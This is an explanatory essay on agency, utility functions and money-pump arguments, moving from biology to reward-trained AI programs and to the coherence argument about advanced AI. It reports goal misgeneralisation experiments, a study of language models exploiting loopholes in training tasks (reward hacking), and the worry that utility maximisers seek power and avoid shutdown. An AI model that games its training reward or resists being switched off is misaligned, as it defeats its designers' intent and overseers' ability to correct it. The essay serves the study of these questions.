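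An animal's inconsistency may also be a by-product. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* distinguishes cases in which selection caused the inconsistency only indirectly. For example, selection might favour a quick rule of thumb that usually works but occasionally produces a cycle. To tell such a case from the two-day bird, we would have to show that the animal does better with the cycle than without it, and the experiments on jays, hummingbirds and worms did not measure this.

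### The dispute over biological agency

A separate argument concerns Okasha's first thesis, that organisms really are agents. Its best-known recent defence comes from the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh. In 2022 they defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, they believe agency can fill gaps that gene-focused research has left in our understanding of how traits develop, what offspring inherit and where new traits come from.

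DiFrisco and Gawne reply that agency explains none of these things. They argue that selection already explains why organisms behave as if they had goals, because organisms whose behaviour led to food or mates left more descendants. If agency means more than adaptation, its defenders should be able to name a goal that selection did not give the organism. A stem cell can't report such a goal as a person can, so if it fails to develop into a specialised cell and dies, we have no way to tell whether it missed its goal or reached it. We also can't define a goal as whatever a system reliably tends towards from different starting points, because death would then count as a goal of animals.

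They also reject the claim that organisms need a special kind of explanation because their parts behave differently in different surroundings. A stem cell becomes one type of cell or another depending on signals from the tissue around it, and biologists explain this by including the signals in the mechanism. Influence can even run from a whole to its parts without agency. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes the protein channels that let charged particles through, and the flow of particles changes the voltage. Calling the voltage an agent adds nothing to this explanation. Nor can experimenters test whether the organism as a whole, rather than its parts, controls a process, because they cannot alter the whole while leaving all the parts alone.

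Sultan answers that the critics have misunderstood the proposal. She says in Quanta Magazine that she and her colleagues are not invoking desire, conscious intention or anything beyond the material world, and that organisms' agency can be tested empirically. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, complains that the critics chose too broad a target. Some of the claims they attribute to defenders of agency, such as that natural selection can't explain it, would be bold, and he agrees that bold claims need strong evidence.

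Defenders also point to cases in which behaviour changes first and genetic change follows. If some animals start eating a new plant, selection begins to favour traits that help them digest it, although no gene made them try it. This does happen, and biologists have studied it for more than a century under names such as the Baldwin effect. Their research supports the claim that what organisms do can direct their evolution, but they did it without a theory of agency, which makes it harder to argue that they need one.

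The philosopher Fermín Fulda, who takes agency seriously, argues in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* for a useful standard: an account of agency should locate it among the causes of what happens and show that some explanation needs it. The sceptics are ahead for now on the second requirement. Okasha himself told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always recognised. The case for agency would look much stronger if its defenders correctly predicted an experimental result that a biologist working with mechanisms and selection had not predicted.

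This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the economist's concept, which was never meant to explain behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne list it separately and accept that the description "maximises utility" is compatible with several explanations, including natural selection and conscious planning. The concept still has to be applied carefully to the kind of example they favour, such as *E. coli* switching on its genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. They prefer to describe this as a system with two stable states rather than as a choice. An economist could say that the cell has revealed a preference for glucose, but two sugars are too few to test for a ranking, just as the two options of running and tumbling were. Researchers could add a third sugar and run the test without deciding whether the cell is an agent in Sultan's sense.

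## A program trained to maximise reward: utility written in by the designer

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself so that it repeats the actions that led to more reward. The designer chooses what the program is trained to maximise, whereas biologists have to argue about what, if anything, an organism maximises. However, the reward may not be the trained program's utility function, because its choices after training may maximise something else.

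### The textbook definition

Russell and Norvig judge whether an agent is rational by a performance measure set from outside the agent. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, summarise the idea as acting to achieve the best expected outcome. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a rational agent can still get a bad outcome.

An economist works in the opposite direction, starting with the choices and looking for a utility function that fits them. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner, designed to pick up dirt, always takes the route that leaves the most dirt behind. Its designer would judge it thoroughly irrational, but an economist would judge it perfectly rational, because its choices maximise a utility function that rises with the amount of dirt left.

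A program that actually maximises its designer's measure meets both standards if we treat whole courses of action as the options, because the measure then serves as its utility function. Its single steps could still form a cycle, like the bird's choices between the thicket, the hedge and the field.

### A corridor with two mines

A small example shows how a reward determines the best behaviour. A simulated robot moves along a corridor of three squares, with a silver mine in the left square and a gold mine in the right. It has two buttons, which move it one square left or right, but it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. Each press earns 2 points if the robot ends up at the silver mine, 3 if it ends up at the gold mine and nothing if it ends up in the middle.

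The designer also chooses a discount factor, here 0.9, which makes a point worth 10% less for each step of delay. Staying at the gold mine for ever is therefore worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 and so on, which adds up to 30.

A policy is a rule that says which button to press in each square. We can find the best one with the Bellman equation, which Benthall and Clark describe as the mathematical backbone of both economic optimisation and modern reinforcement learning:

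V(*x*) = max over *a* of [F(*x*, *a*) + *γ*V(T(*x*, *a*))]

Here V(*x*) is the value of being in square *x* if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. F(*x*, *a*) is the reward for pressing button *a* there, T(*x*, *a*) is the square where the robot ends up, and *γ* is the discount factor. In words, a square is worth the reward from the best button plus the discounted value of the next square. The solution gives the silver mine a value of 27 and the other two squares 30 each:

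| Robot is in | Value of pressing left | Value of pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| Left square (silver) | 2 + 0.9 × 27 = 26.3 | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| Middle square | 2 + 0.9 × 27 = 26.3 | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 |
| Right square (gold) | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 |

The best policy is to press right everywhere. The decision is close only at the silver mine, where the robot has to give up 2 points now to earn 3 a step later on. A computer can find these values by starting with zeros and applying the equation repeatedly. For the first three rounds, staying with the silver looks better, because three rounds amount to looking three steps ahead. In the fourth, leaving overtakes it. (In reinforcement learning the program usually doesn't know F and T, so it has to learn from experience which actions pay.)

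With a discount factor of 0.5, staying with the silver is worth 4 and leaving is worth 3, so the robot should stay. If we square the rewards, to 4 and 9, staying is worth 8 and leaving is worth 9, so it should leave. Squaring keeps the rewards in the same order but changes the best policy. We could replace the diner's utilities for pie, soup and salad with any other numbers in the same order, but we can't do that with rewards, because the program adds them up.

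Working back from the behaviour to the reward is harder. Suppose an observer sees the robot press right in every square, and knows that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the middle square gives no reward. If gold is worth 3, she can infer only that silver is worth no more than 2.7. It might be worth 2, zero or a negative amount.

### What the reward leaves open

If the gold is on the right throughout training, one program might learn to look for the gold and go to it, while another learns only to press right. Both earn the maximum reward, so the reward does not favour either. If somebody then swaps the mines, the first program goes left to the gold and the second goes right to the silver and stays there. The second program's choices still fit a ranking of the squares, but not the one the designer wrote in.

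Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate this in experiments. They trained programs on a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the programs generally ignored it and made their way skilfully to the end of the level.

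Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation", in which the program keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. They distinguish it from a failure of skill, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy.

In another of their games, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests, the program routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. A third program learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

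In each case, something else went along with the reward in training and was probably easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants. Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety* that a program trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own utility function.

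### Later work on goal misgeneralisation

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made programs much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the program then went for coins wherever they were.

The fault is easy to miss because a program that has it can still collect the coin often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a program with the standard training collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline program collected it in 56%, and the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. The same paper describes a program that kept learning in the new levels without any reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard program stayed stuck.

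*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a program to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the program earns and the most it could have earned. Suppose the robot makes one move from the middle square, and the mines are swapped in 1% of training games. Always pressing right earns 1 point less than the best move in those games, or 0.01 points less on average. Training that stops within 0.02 points of the best average could therefore leave this fault in place, but training that keeps the worst regret below 0.02 points would rule it out, because the regret in a swapped game is a full point. The paper proves a general result of this kind and reports that regret-based methods were more robust in simulated grids, though they did not always find the policy that the theory prescribes.

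These remedies still depend on the range of situations in training. Experimenters can scatter coins once they suspect that position matters, but they can't vary every feature that might coincide with a reward. It would therefore be useful to predict from a program's training what it will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem using over 100 training procedures and tests the resulting programs in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

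The framing of a task can matter as well as the reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined language models that learned to exploit loopholes in their training tasks, which made them behave worse on separate tests of misalignment. The effect was smaller when the training instructions presented the exploit as acceptable, a method called "inoculation prompting". Training the models beforehand on invented documents meant to give them a similar belief did not help, even though the models behaved as if they held it.

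### Would the program change its rule?

If the written reward doesn't determine what a trained program pursues, researchers need another way to tell whether it pursues anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on flexibility, which counts a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy were its actions to affect the world differently. A firm passes because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

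The main example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, heading right gets the cheese with probability only 0.3. A mouse that learns of the change, perhaps through repeated trials, and starts heading left passes the test.

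If somebody reverses the robot's buttons after training, the program that always presses right fails, because it ends up at the silver mine and stays there. The program that looks for the gold also fails, because it still presses the button that used to take it to the gold. This program's behaviour is flexible, since it depends on where the gold is, but its rule is fixed. Yet if the designer trains either program again with the buttons reversed, it learns to press left. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a program together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the trained program alone. They treat a thermostat the same way, because its designers would have built it differently for an air conditioner.

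The test can also separate ends from means. If the designer gives every square the same number of points, reversing the buttons should not change which ones the program learns to press, provided training settles ties in a fixed way. This shows that the robot's position mattered only because of the points.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their utilities under certain assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility whatever the experimenter changes. The test therefore combines flexibility with something close to economic rationality. The program that always presses right shows that a system can have consistent preferences without being flexible, because it ranks the squares consistently but would never change its rule.

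In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the test depends on an arbitrary distinction between what a system observes and how its world works. Suppose a light in the corridor shows whether the buttons are reversed, and the robot has learned to use it. We could describe the robot as following one rule that takes account of the light, or as changing its rule when the wiring changes. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies the robot as an agent only under the second description, although the robot does the same thing under both.

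A robot that kept reaching the gold no matter how someone rewired the corridor would need some information about the wiring. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. If a system does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes, an observer who knows its utility function can work out an approximate model of its world from its choices.

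Suppose a program chooses between two medical treatments and its utility is the number of cures. Treatment A cures 60% of patients, and both the program and the experimenter have this figure. Treatment B cures only people with a certain gene. The experimenter tells the program what share of patients have the gene, and it switches to B when the share passes 75%. At 75%, the program's estimated cure rates for the two treatments must be equal, so it must estimate that B cures 80% of people with the gene, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

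This works only because the observer knows the program's utility. If she has to infer both its utility and its beliefs, many combinations fit the same behaviour. A robot that presses right might be seeking gold and treating the gold as being on the right, or it might be seeking silver and wrongly treating the silver as being there.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

An alternative is to ask how useful it is to describe something as pursuing a goal. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One is that the system is pursuing the goal that best fits its behaviour, and the other is that it is a device responding mechanically to its inputs. Kenton and colleagues object that this comparison could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does.

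MacDermott and colleagues' measure also considers only actual behaviour, but gives a score for how well a particular utility function predicts it. For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take a utility function U and predict that the system chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to e^(*β*U(*a*)). The number *β* stands for skill. At 0 every action is equally likely, and as *β* grows the best action becomes nearly certain.
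2. Find the *β* that predicts the system's actual choices best, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice.
3. Subtract the average for random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, can see which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 80%, so the average log probability of the mouse's choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

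We can use the same method on the robot by letting it make one move from the middle square. If the gold is always on the right, both trained programs score 0.69 for the goal of earning points and 0.69 for the goal of being in the right-hand square. If we swap the mines in half the games, at random, the scores separate:

| Program | Goal: points | Goal: right-hand square |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the gold | 0.69 | 0 |
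| Always presses right | 0 | 0.69 |

The second program earns the higher reward in only half the games, so assuming that it aims to earn points predicts its moves no better than guessing. The measure can therefore detect goal misgeneralisation, but only if someone tests the program where the two goals conflict. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on test conditions as one of the measure's limitations.

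This measure comes closer than Kenton and colleagues' test to the economist's question of whether a utility function fits the choices. Doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged. A constant function, the simplest way to make anything count as a maximiser, scores zero because it predicts nothing. But if utility may depend on which button the robot presses, any program with a fixed rule can get the maximum score, so the researcher again has to restrict the function in advance.

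The measure differs from the economic definition in being a matter of degree, like the efficiency index for shoppers. It also gives a score of zero to a shopper who is indifferent between two bundles and tosses a coin, though an economist would call her perfectly rational. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the function predicts its moves perfectly when *β* is negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers who dislike this result could give such scores a minus sign.

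They also calculated scores for policies in a simulated grid, where the program had to reach a goal area without being blown over a cliff. As the area grew from one square to four, the score of the best policy, measured against the designer's reward, fell from 37.8 to 18.9. A larger area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. But when they trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well, even though the designer's reward covered the whole area.

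### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They think it describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in this grid a score of zero. That seems right, because nothing the mouse does there is evidence of whether it is pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also stress that a low score doesn't prove that a goal is absent.

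Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat now or store the food for later. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by finding a situation where they conflict, as we did by swapping the mines. However, she can never list every possible goal, so she can only say which of the goals she thought of predicts the mouse's behaviour best. The same limit applies to the starlings, whose choices fitted the net rate of energy gain better than the other currencies the experimenters compared.

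Other agents make the best move harder to calculate. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that the models are inadequate, and recommend observing groups of agents in realistic simulations instead. Simulations would help, but the observer still has to decide which behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. Approximations may also be enough, as when Jørgensen and colleagues modelled five countries that all affected one another's pollution.

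Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by looking inside the program. Xu and Rivera trained versions of a language model on feedback about either every word-fragment of a text or only one, treating the sparser feedback as a stand-in for a more distant goal. A classifier could then tell the two kinds of model apart by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart. It saw only the networks' weights, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Their result makes it unlikely that a goal is stored in the same place in every network's weights, but it doesn't rule out that a program's activity carries information about its goals.

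Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. The robot supports their claim, because it fails Kenton and colleagues' test on its own but passes when tested together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this claim. If we left the points out of our model of the corridor, their procedure would label the robot's position as its utility.

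However, a measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and we can measure both. Likewise, we can reverse the buttons and see whether the trained program changes its rule. The economic definition also depends on a frame, since the man in the restaurant is consistent only if we count a steak from a good kitchen as a separate dish.

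The comparison with speed is not quite right, because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and theories of agency mostly lack one. Jørgensen and colleagues' conditions for replacing a group with a single chooser serve a similar purpose for one change of frame, between the members and the whole. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions are reasonable.

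## The prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Designers of a reward-trained program may not know what it will pursue in new surroundings, but some researchers expect very capable AI systems to choose as if maximising expected utility, whatever their goals. The prediction combines a theorem about gambles with the claim that a clever trader can take money from anyone who violates the theorem's conditions.

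### Utilities for gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. It concerns choices between lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. The chooser's preferences must satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. The other two hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.
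- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates a violation of continuity with someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

If a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome *ω* has a utility *u*(*ω*) such that, in Levine's notation, lottery L is at least as good as lottery M exactly when

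Σ L(*ω*)*u*(*ω*) ≥ Σ M(*ω*)*u*(*ω*)

Here L(*ω*) is the probability that L gives outcome *ω*, and each sum is a lottery's expected utility.

The diner ranks pie first, soup second and salad third. We can give salad a utility of 0 and pie a utility of 1. To find soup's utility, we look for the gamble between pie and salad that she likes exactly as much as soup for certain. If that gamble gives her a 70% chance of pie and a 30% chance of salad, soup has a utility of 0.7.

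She now chooses between two lotteries. The first gives soup or salad with equal chances, and the second gives pie with a 40% chance and salad otherwise. Their expected utilities are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she takes the second. The axioms explain why. By independence, we can replace the soup in the first lottery with the gamble she likes equally, a 70% chance of pie. This makes the first lottery worth the same to her as a 35% chance of pie, and she prefers a 40% chance.

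Multiplying these utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't affect any choice, so 5, 12 and 15 work as well as 0, 0.7 and 1. But we can no longer use just any numbers in the same order. Squaring the utilities would lower soup to 0.49, below the 0.5 for an even chance of pie or salad, even though the diner prefers soup to that gamble. The gaps between utilities now reflect her preferences between gambles, but they still don't measure pleasure. Soup may have a utility of 0.7 because she loves it or because she dislikes gambling.

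### The Allais choices

Many people violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets, with these prizes:

| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 because it is certain to make them millionaires. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because a 10% chance of winning seems hardly worse than 11% and the prize is five times as large.

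No utilities fit both choices. Lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same on the last 89 tickets, as do lotteries 3 and 4, so those tickets should not affect either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical. In symbols, the first preference requires

0.11*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0)

and the second requires the opposite. Someone could defend both choices by saying that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. That makes "nothing" two different outcomes, much as the man in the restaurant could treat steak from a good kitchen as a separate dish.

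### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves her worse off for certain. Consider the other diner, who prefers pie to soup, soup to salad and salad to pie, and who will pay 1 for each improvement. She starts with pie and 10 in cash:

| Trade | She then holds | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Pie | 10 |
| Pie for salad | Salad | 9 |
| Salad for soup | Soup | 8 |
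| Soup for pie | Pie | 7 |

She has paid 3 for the pie she started with, and the waiter can begin again.

This works only if she considers each offer without looking ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and knows that refusing one ends the series. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would bring her back to pie. She prefers salad to pie, so she refuses the second offer and keeps the salad, having paid 1 for something she likes better.

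Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers, which exploits a diner who plans ahead. The waiter first offers to leave her alone with her pie for a fee of 1. If she refuses, he offers to swap the pie for soup for free. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap it for salad, also for free. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would accept the salad because she prefers it to pie. The second offer is therefore a choice between soup and salad, and she would take the soup. That makes the first offer a choice between soup and pie less 1. If she prefers pie to soup by more than the fee, she pays, although she could have kept her pie for free by refusing all three offers.

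A similar trick works on the Allais choices. Suppose someone holds lottery 4 and would also prefer a certain $1 million to 10 chances in 11 of $5 million. A trader asks for a small fee to go away. If she refuses, and the draw then narrows to the first 11 tickets, he will offer her $1 million in exchange for her remaining chance of $5 million. She knows that she would accept, which would turn her lottery 4 into lottery 3. She prefers lottery 4, even after the fee, so she pays. She could have kept lottery 4 for nothing by refusing both offers. (If she would rather have the 10 chances in 11, the trader can use her preference for lottery 1 over lottery 2 in the same way.)

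Continuity is the exception. Someone who will accept no risk of death for a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and the same sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Gustafsson thinks this comes close to exploitation but admits that it is not quite a money pump, because the buyer gets a slightly smaller chance of dying in return.

### From money pumps to AI

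The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in papers of 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, later developed it. The argument has three steps:

1. If a system's choices do not fit the maximising of expected utility, it is liable to lose things it values for nothing in return.
2. Sufficiently capable systems will avoid such losses.
3. So sufficiently capable systems will choose as if maximising expected utility.

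This prediction worries people because, for a wide range of utility functions, a maximiser has reason to gain power over its surroundings and to avoid being switched off. The argument for it was still being made in September 2026, when Levine wrote that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started, so competition may favour agents that fit the model of a maximiser, even if nobody designed them that way.

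Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the first step. Omohundro described his version of the 1944 theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The 1944 theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments concern bets that are certain to lose, but they constrain a person's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect inconsistency with loss, but they depend on premises about how agents choose, which could be false.

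One commenter answered by proving that if an agent has a price for every switch from one situation to another, and no loop of switches would make it lose money overall, then its preferences cannot form a cycle of three. The commenter acknowledged that having a price for every switch already assumes complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is not enough to make an agent an expected utility maximiser. The two largely agreed about the mathematics but differed over whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated. Either way, a prediction about AI needs some reason to expect complete preferences.

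### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the owner of the egg prefers neither. If she is indifferent, as she would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it. But if she still has no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar, she is not indifferent. She has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

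A utility function cannot represent a gap in preferences. Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. She has no preference between A and B, or between A− and B, so a utility function would have to assign all three the same number. But she prefers A to A−, so A would also need a higher number than A−. (*Why Not Subagents?* gives a similar example with pizzas.) She may have to choose when someone offers her A− or B, but she can pick one arbitrarily without regarding them as equally good.

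A trader can take advantage of the gap. He offers her B for A, then A− for B. She may accept both trades, because in each case she has no preference between the two options. If she does, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less. Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it, since she could have refused either trade without going against them.

Thornley suggests that an agent can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. She turned down A when she took the album, and A− is worse than A, so under this rule she keeps the album.

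The rule will not make her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between C and D, and she prefers C. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it excluded C, which would mean that C is worse than A. D is worse than C, so by transitivity D is worse than A as well. Everything she could get by turning down A would then be worse than A, so if she had planned ahead, she would have kept A.

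Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the idea into a formal rule that compares whole plans instead of single trades, and distinguishes two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, which is a harder standard to meet. The woman with the egg is unexploitable in the two trades above without any special rule, but only a rule like Thornley's guarantees that she is opportunistic.

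Other philosophers had already questioned completeness for reasons unrelated to AI. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. He argues that it is enough for them to satisfy a condition named after Kotaro Suzumura, which forbids the same kind of chain as GARP.

### Gustafsson's four offers

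Gustafsson agrees that the two trades are a poor money pump, though for a different reason. The owner of the egg should refuse the first trade as a precaution, because it might lead to A−, which is worse than the egg, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to it. He then constructs a series of offers that exploits this caution. Assume that a few dollars more or less never give her a preference between the egg and the album.

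| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the egg and pays $1 | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the egg and pays $2 | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Swaps the egg for the album | Gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | Keeps the egg |

Again she reasons backwards:

- At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse.
- At offer 3, refusing might leave her with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and cannot bring her anything she prefers to the album. She would therefore accept.
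- Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album. She has no preference, so she might do either.
- At offer 1, refusing might cost her $2 instead of $1, and cannot bring her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays the dollar.

She could have kept the egg without losing anything by refusing all four offers, but this time being cautious requires her to take the loss at the first step.

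Thornley's rule also protects her from this series of offers. It forbids her to take the album less $1 at offer 4 if she refused the album at offer 3, and to pay $2 at offer 2 if she refused to pay $1 at offer 1. So if she refuses the first offer, she can only end up with the egg or the album, free of charge, and she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson objects that the rule takes past options into account. On his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. By offer 4 the album without a fee is no longer available, so her earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. Her only reason for avoiding the album with a $1 fee would be that she could once have had it without one.

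This is a good objection if the question is what rationality requires, as it is for Gustafsson, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines. An engineer could build a system that keeps a list of the options it has refused and never settles for anything worse than one of them. The system would avoid these losses whether or not it had a good reason to consult the list. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and take the success of such rules as evidence against Gustafsson's principle itself.

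Another objection is that the rule fills in the gaps in her preferences. Once the woman has given up the egg, she refuses A− in favour of the album, as she would if she preferred the album. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that Petersen's proposal just fills in the gaps at the very start. Within one series of trades, a utility function might indeed fit everything an observer sees. But the observer could start again and offer her the album or A− before she has refused anything. If she sometimes picks A−, her choices still don't fit a ranking that puts the album above it.

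Gaps also make it unclear how to choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances of slightly better prizes, which is a reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, the owner would have no preference between the boxes if she could see inside, which suggests that she may take either. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the first argument. An AI system with gaps would need a policy for such cases, and the need to avoid sure losses does not determine which policy it should have.

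Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness. That is true of the axioms in the form the theorem requires, but the arguments for some weaker versions do not need completeness. The money pumps against cycles of strict preference and against the Allais choices both work without it. So even if Thornley is right about gaps, money pumps still give a capable system a reason to avoid the most blatant inconsistencies, though they do not show that all its choices will fit one utility function.

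### The price of consistency

The second step of the argument, that capable systems will avoid exploitable preferences, is also open to doubt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

A money pump does harm only if someone operates it, and the operator has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Such a person could often use simpler methods, such as lying about the goods, which work just as well on a system with perfectly consistent preferences. Learning to detect lies might therefore be a better use of effort than removing every inconsistency. Many company boards decide by majority vote even though this can produce Condorcet's cycle, presumably because voting has advantages and few people are waiting to exploit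 the cycles.

Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter how often money pumps occur, because whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations she happens to meet. But their frequency matters a great deal for predicting which systems people will build and keep.

Consistency also takes computation. A buyer choosing among 50 items whose values depend on one another has 2⁵⁰ possible bundles to compare, or about a quadrillion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a result by Modibo Camara, who showed that a computer can make rational choices in a reasonable time for some simple kinds of utility function but not for a large class of others. For that class, a system that obeys the axioms must give up even approximating its utility function, so a system that approximates the function and breaks the axioms might be more capable.

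Competition may not remove inconsistency either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility. A trader who charges the diner 1 for each swap can expect rivals to undercut that price until there is no profit in the swap. Competition may still select for maximisers, as Levine suggests, but how strongly it does so depends on the market.

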